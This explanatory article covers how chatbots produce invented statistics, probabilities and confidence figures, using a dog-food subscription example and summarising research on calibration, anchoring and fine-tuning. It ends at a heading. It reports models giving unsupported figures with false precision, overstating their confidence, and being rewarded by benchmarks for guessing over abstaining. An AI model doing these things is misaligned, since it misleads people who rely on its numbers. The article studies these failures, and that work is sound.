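# Fabricated numerical estimates in AI outputs and their influence on human judgment

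## What makes a number fabricated

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer many questions with numbers, including the size of a market, the success rate of a treatment, the chance that a law passes and next year's sales. Some of these numbers come from a document or a calculation. A *fabricated number* is one presented as informative that rests on no source, calculation or tested record of accuracy. It looks the same as a number that has such support. A reader may shift an estimate toward it simply because they saw it, and may then repeat the number in a budget, a report or a court filing.

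These figures are written by *language models*, programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. They do this by predicting the next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. A figure such as 73.4 may take several tokens, such as one for the 73, one for the point and one for the 4. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, attributes the persistence of false output to this design, in which the model picks likely next words from statistical patterns in its training data. A model can produce digits this way without any measurement behind them. Many chatbots can also search the web or run a calculation, and a figure produced with that help may be based on a measurement.

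### One question, three replies

Suppose someone is planning a monthly subscription business for dog food and treats. Her spreadsheet needs a retention rate, the share of new customers who still subscribe after six months, and she asks a chatbot for the exact figure. No public source has it, because the business has not opened and the published figures describe other companies in other years.

The chatbot could reply "73.4%". It could also give a rough guess, label it as a guess, and explain the reasoning, or it could decline to give a figure, which researchers call *abstention*.

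Making the guess takes some work. Recharge, whose software runs subscriptions for online shops, publishes averages for its merchants. *The State of Subscription Commerce 2022* (Recharge, 2022) reports that pet brands kept 44% of their subscribers after six months in 2021. *The State of Subscription Commerce 2023* (Recharge, 2023) gives an average of 45% for 2022 across all types of product. The guess can also start from churn, the share of subscriptions that customers cancel in a given period. BARK (2022), the company behind the dog-toy subscription BarkBox, reported average monthly churn of 7.0% for its 2022 fiscal year. If 7% leave every month, 93% stay, and 0.93 to the sixth power is about 0.65, so about 65% would remain after six months.

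That is probably too optimistic for a new shop, because BARK's average includes long-standing subscribers, who quit more slowly than new ones. Recharge's *Subscription churn is front-loaded* (2026) puts churn among pet brands at 27.8% at the first two renewals and 6.5% from the sixth order onward. It also lists cancellation rates for each of the first five renewals across all Recharge merchants. Multiplying the shares who stay (0.759 × 0.729 × 0.834 × 0.876 × 0.899) shows that about 36% of subscribers remain after the fifth renewal.

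An honest reply might be, "The rate is probably between 35% and 65%, with 45% as a starting point. These figures come from other companies' customers, so your own count will be a better guide once you have one." The founder can check every step of that estimate, but she has no way to check 73.4%. On 1,000 sign-ups, she would expect 734 paying customers at month six using the invented figure, and 440 using the 2021 average for pet brands.

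If the model abstains, she avoids the invented number but also misses the 44%, which she could have used, and she still has a spreadsheet cell to fill.

### What can stand behind a figure

*Grounding* is what justifies believing a figure: a source that states it, a calculation that yields it, or a track record of accuracy on similar estimates.

A source counts only if its author measured the thing in question or reports someone else's measurement of it. Shao reports that in February 2025, Google's AI Overview cited an April Fool's satire about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Although the answer had a source, the satire gave readers no reason to believe it.

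Correct arithmetic can't make an estimate sound when its inputs are wrong or missing. The 65% above follows correctly from a constant churn of 7%, but that assumption does not hold. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, separate "numerical competence", the ability to compute correctly, from "numerical discipline", the tendency to leave out absolute figures when the input contains none. They asked models to summarize financial texts that contained no absolute amounts. The original model, Mistral-7B, put an invented sum of money into 0.8% of its summaries, while versions with further training on financial material did so in 90 to 100% of theirs. Mistral-7B is small, so these rates are weak evidence about today's leading models, but they show that a model can get better at the language of finance while becoming more likely to invent figures. Li and Liu also count unsupported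 claims about quantities as fabrications when they contain no digits, such as "maintained stable debt levels".

The third form, a track record, matters most for probabilities, and it depends on *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the statements turn out true. If a model gives 70% to each of 200 statements and 140 are true, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 110 are true, the statements it rated at 70% were true 55% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A useful record also shows higher probabilities on the days when it rains. And the record has to come from similar questions, since good results on elections are little evidence of accuracy about dog food.

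How the definition applies depends on the kind of number:

- A *statistic* describes something that has already happened, such as the share of a shop's customers who stayed. Somebody counted, or could have. If the figure comes from neither a count nor a calculation on counts, it is fabricated.
- A *probability* is harder to catch out. Say a chatbot gives the founder a 70% chance of breaking even in her first year, and she does not. The 70% may still have been sound, because three times in ten such a venture should fail. One outcome settles very little, so the grounding has to come from elsewhere: the frequency of success among comparable businesses, a calculation from her costs and prices, or a record of calibrated answers to questions of this sort.
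- A *forecast*, say 4,000 subscribers by the end of next year, concerns something that nobody can look up yet. A document may contain the forecast, but that only moves the question to whoever made it. What can ground it is a calculation from stated inputs (sign-ups per month, churn at each renewal) or the scored record of the forecaster, which some AI forecasting systems now have.

Grounding comes in degrees, so some cases will be borderline. The 44% is solid for pet brands on Recharge in 2021, weaker for pet brands in general, and weaker still for one shop that does not exist yet. The invented 73.4% is clearly fabricated, because it isn't based on any evidence.

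### Miscopied, stale and rough figures

Researchers usually treat invented figures as a kind of *hallucination*, the general term for fluent output that is false or unsupported. *Benford's Curse* (2025) notes that numerical hallucination has no universally accepted definition, and lists miscounting and wrongly reproduced numbers alongside fabricated values. Solatorio's *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) defines numeric hallucination as numbers that deviate from the available data. This definition works well where data exist, but there are no data for the founder's question, so the answer cannot be checked against a right value.

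Fabrication also differs from ordinary mistakes in how it can be fixed. Recharge's *There's a fresh wave of pet-food M&A* (2026) reports that about 76% of pet subscriptions renew. This is a rate per renewal, and a customer faces several renewals in six months. A chatbot that gave 76% as the six-month retention rate would be badly wrong, but a reader who opened the article could find the error and its cause. Solatorio gives a smaller example, in which a model puts the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 at 6% when the official figure is 5.7%. Rounding to the nearest whole number makes 6% defensible, but "6.0%" would not be, because it implies accuracy to the tenth.

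A stale figure was once correct, like the 44% when a chatbot presents it as this year's rate. Another example is Retail Dive's report, from a McKinsey survey of 5,093 consumers in November 2017, that over half of subscribers cancel within six months. Adding the year fixes most of the problem and lets the reader decide how much has changed since.

An honest order-of-magnitude estimate may be further from the truth than either of these, but it is not fabricated, because someone can follow the steps from its inputs to its result and the width of its stated range fits the evidence. Labeling a number as an estimate is not enough. "Roughly 73%, based on industry benchmarks" is still fabricated if there are no benchmarks; the hedge and the vague attribution only make it sound more careful. A worked estimate is also fabricated if the model made up its inputs.

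### Right by luck, and without intent

A fabricated figure can be correct, because a figure is fabricated when it lacks support. If the founder opened her shop and found after six months that exactly 73.4% of her customers had stayed, the chatbot's reply would still have given her no reason to expect that figure. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, make the same point about unsupported additions in general. In their example, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail that isn't in the reference text. They class the addition as a hallucination and say that it may well be true.

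A model may have learned Recharge's 44% during training and later write it without naming the report. The number is not fabricated, because it has a source, but the reader cannot tell it from an invented one. To check that a figure is grounded, and so worth believing, the reader needs its *provenance*, a record of the dataset, document or calculation it came from.

A number can be fabricated without any intent to deceive. Shao argues that AI hallucinations differ from most human misinformation because they arise without beliefs, motives or any awareness of what is accurate. This difference matters little to the person who receives the number. Whether a consultant invents 73.4% to please a founder or a model generates it token by token, the founder has no evidence for it.

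### Accuracy, precision and false precision

The decimal in 73.4% helps make the number convincing because it suggests precision, which is easy to confuse with accuracy. In its vocabulary, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines *measurement accuracy* as the closeness of a measured value to the true one and warns against calling this "precision". Precision is how closely repeated measurements agree with one another. A bathroom scale that reads 70.1, 70.0 and 70.1 kilograms for a person who weighs 75 is precise but inaccurate. In everyday speech, a "precise" number can also mean one with many digits or a narrow range.

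*False precision* means more digits, or a narrower range, than the evidence allows. *Good Laboratory Practice for Rounding Expanded Uncertainties and Calibration Values* (2019), from the US standards institute NIST, tells laboratories to round a result to the same decimal place as its rounded uncertainty. If a weight needs a correction of 1.3578 milligrams and the uncertainty is 0.5775, the laboratory reports 1.36 ± 0.58. By the same reasoning, an estimate that could be off by 15 percentage points should not include a decimal.

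Even a real count would rarely justify the .4 in 73.4%. Suppose a shop followed 1,000 customers and 734 stayed. The figure is exact for those customers, but as an estimate of the shop's underlying retention rate it has a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way. That margin comes from the usual formula for 95% confidence, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of customers. Reducing it to 0.05 points, enough to support the first decimal, would take about 3 million customers, more than the 2.3 million active subscriptions BARK had in March 2022.

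Readers take a number's extra digits as information. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that speakers use round numbers for approximate values. A figure like 52 implies that somebody knows the value is not 50.

False precision and fabrication often occur together, but either can occur alone. Recharge rounded its benchmarks to whole percentages, so a chatbot that writes one of them as "44.0%" adds false precision to a real figure. A chatbot that writes "about 70%" with no basis has fabricated the number, but without false precision.

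In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how often each problem arises. They split GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 factual prompts into 11,705 claims, not only numerical ones, wrote a vaguer version of each, and checked the claims against the evidence. The evidence supported 92.3% of the original claims. Their totals imply that of the remaining 900 or so, about 250 had a vaguer version that the evidence supported, and about 650 failed in both versions. So a bit more than a quarter of the unsupported claims were only too specific. The founder's 73.4% belongs with the other 650, because rounding it to "about 70%" would still leave her with a figure that nobody measured or worked out.

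## How a model writes a statistic it has no source for

Suppose the dog-food founder asks for her exact retention rate and the reply begins, "The six-month retention rate is". The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and after those words a number is by far the most likely. The software running the model picks one token, often by a random draw weighted by the probabilities. If it picks 73, the model computes new probabilities for the text ending in 73, and the process repeats until the figure is complete.

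Nothing in this loop checks for a source. If the right figure had appeared often in the training data, its digits would have high probabilities and the loop would write them. If it had not, the probabilities would still add up to 1, and the highest would go to digits that fit what the model had learned from numbers in similar sentences. The model could have avoided giving a figure by starting with "I don't know", but few continuations other than a number fit after "The six-month retention rate is".

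### A preference for small digits

When a model has no source for a statistic, the digits it writes depend partly on how often each digit appears in its training text. In many collections of real-world numbers, small first digits are more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the share of numbers that start with digit d as log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. *Benford's Curse* reports that digits in Olmo-Mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text, follow this pattern closely.

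The researchers then tested whether models learn this preference for small digits. They assembled seven kinds of arithmetic problem, with over 1,000 examples of each, whose correct answers use the digits 0 to 9 equally often, so a model without a preference would write each digit about 10% of the time. Mistral-7B often wrote 1 more than 12% of the time and wrote 8 and 9 far too rarely, and the other five open models also favored small digits. The skew was even stronger at the first wrong digit of an incorrect answer.

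The preference emerges mainly in the last layers of the network. When the researchers switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favored the digit 1, Mistral-7B's share of 1s on one task fell from 21.6% to 10.7%. This corrected some wrong answers. For an equation whose solution is 16, a model that had written 161 now wrote 16. But it also made some correct answers wrong, and across four models and four tasks, accuracy rose or fell by less than 1.5 percentage points.

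Digit frequency has a real but small influence. It would not produce 73.4% by itself, since Benford's law gives 7 as the first digit only 5.8% of the time. The surrounding words probably matter more, because they make typical retention rates more likely. The experiment used arithmetic problems and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), so it doesn't measure how digit bias affects a model's answer when someone asks for a statistic.

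### Facts that appear once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason why models write false specifics. Its argument starts with *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to reproduce the patterns in a huge body of text. A model can learn the patterns behind some facts, such as spellings, but other facts, such as birthdays, are arbitrary, and a model can learn a particular person's birthday only if the text includes it.

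Kalai and colleagues show that, after pretraining, a model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. The number of facts seen once indicates how many were never seen, just as a birdwatcher who has spotted many species only once has probably missed many others.

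The proof compares writing statements with judging them. Imagine a pile of plausible statements, half true and half false, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. Then

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − V/E − δ

where V and E are the numbers of valid and false statements the model could make, and δ measures miscalibration, which the paper argues is small after pretraining. Take a person whose birthday never appeared in the training text. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so V/E is about 0.003. With nothing to go on, the model sorts no better than a coin toss, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 0.003, or 99.7%. A random guess among 365 dates is wrong equally often.

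A model has even less to go on for the founder's retention rate than for a rare birthday, because no training text could contain it. Still, the theorem doesn't make invention inevitable. According to the paper, a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, although it would fail at the aim of pretraining, which is to match the text it learned from. The theorem also describes a model straight out of pretraining. Companies then put their models through *post-training*, further training that teaches them to answer questions helpfully and can reduce hallucination, so the theorem alone can't explain why models still guess.

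### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame the way models are tested. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose two models each know 60 of the answers on a 100-question test. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 right. The model that guesses scores higher, 64 to 60, despite giving 36 false answers. Developers who use such scores to choose among versions of a model will tend to keep the one that guesses.

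The remedy is to penalize wrong answers. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala describes a scheme that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error. heise online's *How OpenAI explains why LLMs appear confident when they have no idea* describes the same proposal as a confidence target, where the model should answer only if its confidence is above a set level.

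The size of the penalty follows from the target. Let p be the model's chance of being right and c the penalty for being wrong. On average an answer earns

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

and abstaining earns 0. Answering therefore pays only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make that break-even point equal a chosen target t, set c = t/(1 − t), so that a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3. If a model has a 90% chance of being right, its expected score from answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. On the 100-question test, the cautious model still scores 60 points, while the guessing model's score falls to 64 − 36 × 3 = −44. When t is 0, wrong answers carry no penalty, as on the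 ordinary exam.

Under this rule, a model should not give the founder 73.4%, because an unsupported figure is very unlikely to be right to the decimal. It could give "between 35% and 65%" if the true rate is likely enough to fall in that range. The rule works only if the model can estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Changing the tests is also only one part of training a model to abstain.

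The benchmark account is a plausible argument about incentives, but Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical", and it doesn't show how much of today's guessing comes from the scoring. Progress is also possible without changing the scoring. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, but still hallucinates.

### Training that teaches the shape of a report

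Later training can also encourage invented figures more directly, by teaching a model what kind of document to write. Li and Liu found in a September 2026 study that financial training made a small model invent sums of money. They designed the experiment to separate the effects of different training material.

One experiment compared Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general chat model, with two specialized versions of it. One version was trained on about 1,000 examples of financial writing, such as earnings summaries. The other was trained on the same examples plus 500 questions and answers about finance and 2,000 calculation exercises. All three models summarized the same 240 texts, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 came from annual reports filed by US companies. Half of the texts contained absolute amounts, while the rest contained none but could include percentages. The models always chose the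 most likely token, without random sampling.

A program flagged summaries containing sums of money, identified by a currency marker, that it could not trace to the source text. The table gives the share of summaries flagged, with 95% confidence intervals. Each share is based on 120 texts.

| Model | Texts without amounts | Texts with amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral-7B | 0.8% (0.1 to 4.6) | 11.7% (7.1 to 18.6) |
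| Trained on financial writing | 96.7% (91.7 to 98.7) | 69.2% (60.4 to 76.7) |
| Trained on writing, questions and calculations | 90.0% (83.3 to 94.2) | 91.7% (85.3 to 95.4) |

The first column is the stronger evidence, because its source texts contain no amounts for a summary to copy. The difference between the original model and the other two is far too large to be chance. In the second column, the program flagged 14 of the original model's summaries, all of real annual reports, but Li and Liu say the model had copied genuine amounts in a format that triggered false alarms. The same problem may inflate the specialized models' rates. On synthetic texts with amounts, the program flagged none of the original model's summaries and 58.8% and 95.0% of the specialized models'.

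Li and Liu conclude that practice in calculation made the model invent sums more often. In their tables, the overall rate was 82.5% after training on writing alone and 90.8% after training that added calculation practice (the abstract says 98% for the latter). But the increase comes entirely from texts that contained amounts. On texts without them, the version with calculation practice invented sums slightly less often, and the intervals for the two versions overlap.

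The larger amount of training data doesn't seem to be the cause. Another version, trained only on 3,500 examples of financial writing, had an overall fabrication rate of 64.6%. The rate would probably have been higher if the model hadn't got stuck repeating one sentence on synthetic texts, which left less room for it to invent anything.

The version trained on writing put the same invented figure, "USD 3.3 billion", into 37% of its summaries, whatever the text was about, and the other specialized version put "USD 1011 million" into half of its own. One source text reported that a company's data center revenue had risen by 142% but gave no amounts. The original model repeated the 142%, but the version trained on writing gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of USD 1,038 million.

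Li and Liu call this "template injection". The models had learned that a financial summary contains revenue, growth and cash flow, and they filled in those figures even when the source did not contain them. A business plan has similar figures to fill in, including the retention rate.

### A number in the question

A user can unintentionally influence the figure a model invents. The model continues the whole text it is given, including the question, so a number in the question changes the probabilities of the digits in the answer. *Anchoring* occurs when a previously seen number shifts a later estimate toward it, even if the number is uninformative. If the founder writes, "A friend guessed 80%. What will my rate be?", the reply may drift toward 80%. She could then mistake it for independent support for her friend's guess.

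Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measured this drift in the model's answer probabilities. One prompt said a spinner had stopped at 10, asked whether the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than 10, and then asked for an estimate. A second prompt used 65. For each prompt, Valencia-Clavijo recorded the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% and averaged the answers, weighted by those probabilities. The difference between the two averages shows how far the spinner's number shifted the model's estimate.

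Across five such questions and six small open models (Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B, Phi-2, Falcon-RW-1B and the older GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M), the median shift was 7.17 percentage points. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a 20-point shift in people given the same two anchors, but they used a single question, so the comparison is loose. The models also varied considerably, and Llama-2-7B sometimes moved away from the anchor.

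Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model through which a number in the prompt influences its answer. They gave models 100 questions with nine possible answers each, and opened each prompt with a sentence about a number on a slot machine, or a control version with a string of Xs in place of the number. Answers from the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B shifted by 14% of the answer range toward a low number and by 20% toward a high one. For the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, the shifts were 6% and 2%.

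Owusu and colleagues then kept selected internal connections as they were in the control run and gave all the others their values from the anchored run. Keeping a limited set of connections this way undid most of the anchor's effect, and high and low anchors worked through largely the same ones. They also cite earlier work in which models with low confidence remained susceptible to anchors even when their answers were accurate, while confident models could resist anchors even when they were wrong. If that holds generally, anchors should have the most influence on questions where the model has no stored answer, such as the founder's question.

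Newer models look sturdier at first sight. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used 50 factual questions and set the anchors at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5. The prompt said that the number came from an unrelated random-number generator. Jhang's anchoring index is

ln(estimate after high anchor ÷ estimate after low anchor) ÷ ln(high anchor ÷ low anchor)

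so 0 means that the anchor had no effect and 1 means that the estimates moved in full proportion to it. The small model Qwen3-8B scored about 0.946. Its high anchor was 2.25 times its low one, and at that index the estimates differ by a factor of about 2.15. The larger gpt-oss-120b scored 0.039, which is a difference of about 3%. GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indices. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one lowered Qwen3-8B's index to 0.338 but raised that of gpt-oss-120b to 0.197, so it is not a dependable fix.

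These results offer little reassurance about invented statistics, because every question had a factual answer and a preliminary screen indicated that GPT-6.1-sol already knew too many of the answers for a proper test of anchoring. A model that knows a building's height doesn't need a random number to estimate it, but the same model might still rely on a friend's guess of 80% when a question has no factual answer.

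The results of such experiments also depend heavily on their design. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring test, covering every combination of nine models, three system prompts (background instructions to the model), three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. The anchoring index is typically 0.3 to 0.6 in humans, but it was negative in some versions, meaning that the estimates moved away from the anchor, and above 1 in others. A researcher could report human-like anchoring or no anchoring depending on which versions they picked, and either choice would look reasonable.

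Vaccaro offers this as a demonstration and doesn't claim to settle whether models anchor, so figures like 7.17 points or 0.946 apply only to the models, questions and wording that produced them. The safest reading is that a number in the prompt can move a model's estimate, but nobody can predict how far from another experiment's results. Someone who wants an independent estimate can leave their own guess out of the prompt.

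### How often it happens

The most useful measurement would put many questions like the founder's to current models and count the invented answers. Li and Liu's test on texts without amounts comes close, because the amounts in the summaries could not have come from the source. But the rates of 90% and 96.7% are for specialized versions of one small model. The original model's rate was 0.8%, so the higher rates are weak evidence about models in general.

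In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked larger models a few questions, including one about Kalai's 2001 doctoral dissertation. None of the models searched the web. GPT-4o gave the year as 2002, DeepSeek-R1 as 2005 and Llama 4 Scout as 2007, each with a different wrong title. This fact has a source, however, and three replies to one question are too few to estimate a rate. The GPT-5.4 test by Huang and colleagues is much larger, but it covered factual claims of every kind. None of these results shows how often a leading model of late 2026 invents a statistic that no source could supply.

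Fabricated statistics are hard to count partly because a model may not detect that it has made something up. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on to review a model's answers honestly after they are given, with access to the model's internal state. Their training examples covered 11 kinds of problem, including flattery, hidden goals and fabricated statistics, and came from six models in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In tests on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B, an add-on trained on some of these problems could usually detect the others.

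Fabricated statistics were the exception, with very poor detection unless the training had included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model that flatters a user is knowingly acting against the user's interests, whereas a model can write an invented figure without representing it as false. To detect the fabrication, the model would have to distinguish figures it invented from figures it remembers from training. This explanation is a hypothesis, but the poor detection is a reason not to rely on asking a chatbot whether its number is real.

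### Asking again

A simple alternative is to ask the same question several times, in a new conversation each time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn. Even without looking up the birthday, a reader can tell that at least two of the dates are wrong and that the model has no reliable answer. If the founder gets 73.4%, then 68%, then 81.2%, she can draw the same conclusion.

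A model that gives different figures each time it is asked the same question may have made them up. But a genuine estimate can also move between 40% and 50% when the model starts from a different benchmark. Readers can tell the two apart by reading the model's working.

Agreement between repeated answers is weaker evidence than disagreement, because it shows only that the model's probabilities are concentrated on one answer. A model that gives an invented figure 90% of its probability will produce it three times in a row about 73% of the time (0.9³). If the software always takes the most likely token, as in Li and Liu's experiment, the same prompt should return the same figure every time. An answer can also recur because the model has learned a stock figure, like the "USD 1011 million" in half of one version's summaries, or because many web pages repeat the same false statistic. Kalai and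 colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, but the correct answer is 1.

An invented figure is less likely to pass the test by accident if the founder varies the question. The founder could ask about cat food or razors instead, or mention a friend's guess of 20% in one conversation and 90% in another. If the model gives 73.4% for every product, it is probably a stock figure. If the answer changes with the friend's guess, the model is taking its number from the prompt. An invented figure could still pass these checks, so even a stable answer needs a source or a calculation to support it.

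## How a model produces a probability or a forecast

If the dog-food founder doubts the 73.4%, she may ask the chatbot how sure it is, and it may answer "90%". A percentage that a model writes about its own answer is its *stated confidence*. The model writes this percentage token by token, like any other number, although it looks like a measurement of the model's internal state.

The model computes probabilities internally, though chatbots rarely show them. Suppose it answers a multiple-choice question by giving the token B a probability of 62%, C 25% and the other two letters the rest, and writes B. When the user asks how sure it is, the model computes new probabilities for the tokens that could follow that request, and the most likely may be 95, though no step in the process compares that number with the 62.

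The internal probability is the chance that the model writes B, and it matches the chance that B is right only if the model is well calibrated. In free text, the probability is also split among different wordings of the same answer.

### A few favorite numbers

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) examined which percentages models write to express confidence. They gave six models 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 1,319 grade-school math problems and 817 questions designed to attract common misconceptions. After each answer, the model had to state its confidence as a whole number from 0 (none) to 100 (absolute certainty).

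The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available values. Each model's three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its responses. The table gives the single most common value, averaged over the three sets of questions.

| Model | Most common confidence | Share of responses | Accuracy at that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% |
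| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% |

When GPT-5.2 stated 95% confidence, it made 15 errors per 100 answers instead of the 5 that figure implies. Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong on about a fifth of the answers it reported as absolutely certain. These gaps may be overstated. GPT-5.2 solved only 78% of the grade-school problems, which is low for a leading model, so the way the experiment collected or marked answers may have lowered its score.

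Dai and Wang attribute the clustering largely to how often round numbers appear in training text. GPT-5.2 chose a multiple of five 94.2% of the time. When Dai and Wang changed the scale to run from 3 to 38, GPT-5.2 still chose a multiple of five in 58.3% of its responses, although only 7 of the 36 allowed values were multiples of five. On the same scale, more than a fifth of Qwen3-30B's responses fell clearly outside the permitted range. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence, the models' answers still clustered near the top.

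### Measuring the gap

The usual summary of such gaps is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

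- It gives 95% to 60 answers, of which 51 are right. Accuracy is 85%, so the gap is 0.10.
- It gives 80% to 30 answers, of which 21 are right. Accuracy is 70%, and the gap is again 0.10.
- It gives 50% to 10 answers, of which 7 are right. The gap is 0.20, this time because the model was underconfident.

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.11, so stated confidence differs from accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. In Dai and Wang's experiment, ECE ranged from 0.08 for GPT-5.2 to 0.17 for Qwen3-30B.

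The choice of bins can change the ECE. For example, a model might give 50 answers at 91% confidence, all of them right, and 50 at 99%, of which 45 are right. In a single bin from 90% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the ECE is zero. In separate bins, each group is off by 9 points. The problem is worse when confidence levels cluster, because most answers fall into one or two bins. For GPT-5.2 on the general-knowledge questions, Dai and Wang got an ECE of 0.082 with bins of equal width and 0.051 with bins holding equal numbers of answers, using the same responses.

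Calibration improved when models gave their confidence on a coarser scale. With whole numbers from 0 to 20, the expected calibration error fell from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.15 to 0.11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Dai and Wang also measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to the information available, with 1 meaning no loss. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. All six models improved, as did a seventh added for this comparison, and the advantage held under changes in prompt wording and random sampling in the one or two models checked. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse and did worse than the standard one for nearly every model. The gains from the 0 to 20 scale were modest, and the models' confidence still did not match their accuracy.

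### Confidence that adds up to 300%

If exactly one of a question's four options is right, a model's confidences in the four should add up to 100%. To test this, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed each option in turn in the conversation as the model's own answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. Across six open models, the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on how they asked.

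Part of the excess arose because the models gave higher confidence to answers that appeared to be their own. When the same options appeared in the user's message, the totals fell to between 135% and 243%. Measured as a percentage, confidence in an answer averaged 18.1 points higher when it appeared as the model's own. A smaller check of GPT-5.2 found the same bias, at 11.2 points. Someone who wants a less overconfident figure can therefore paste the chatbot's answer into a new conversation as a candidate answer and ask how likely it is to be right. This removes only some of the overconfidence, since the totals were still above 100%.

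Post-training, which produces the version that chatbot users see, also makes a model's internal probabilities less reliable. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared each model before and after post-training, using the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points but added about 13 points to the calibration error, and putting the question in chat format added almost 3 more.

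Another explanation for the mismatch is that stated confidence reflects a model's commitment to its answer more than the answer's chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence. Later, they were shown their answer again and chose whether to submit it to a user or reply "I don't know". The models were not told about this second step before they gave the rating.

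One way to judge a confidence measure is to pick a right and a wrong answer at random and check how often the right one has the higher confidence. Guessing would score 50%. In four models that answer without a reasoning stage, stated confidence on a scale of 0 to 100 scored 51% to 68%, while internal token probabilities scored 62% to 80%. Dai and Wang's models scored higher, at 74% to 88%, but on easier questions. Stated confidence predicted whether the model would later submit its answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by a median of 20 points. For token probabilities, the median difference was about 2 points.

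Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would submit its answer, but barely predicted whether the answer was right. The same pattern appeared in four reasoning models. In Gemma 4, changing the internal activity associated with stated confidence also changed how often the model submitted answers, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. On this account, a stated confidence of 90% mainly indicates that the model will submit its answer.

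A model's internal activity can contain information about whether an answer is right that its stated confidence leaves out. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested Gemma 3 4B, a small model that gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its trivia answers but got only 57.2% right. Its stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 55% of the time, compared with 70% for a measure based on token probabilities and up to 84% for a simple classifier based on the model's internal activity. Cacioli then trained the model on confidence labels that reflected how many of ten attempts at each question had succeeded. After training, its stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones 77% of the time, but it almost always gave either 5% or 95%, and its trivia accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points. This result came from an unplanned follow-up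 to a failed experiment, so it needs to be replicated.

The founder's question has no known answer, so a stated confidence of 90% in an invented retention rate has even less to draw on.

### Forecasts from a column of numbers

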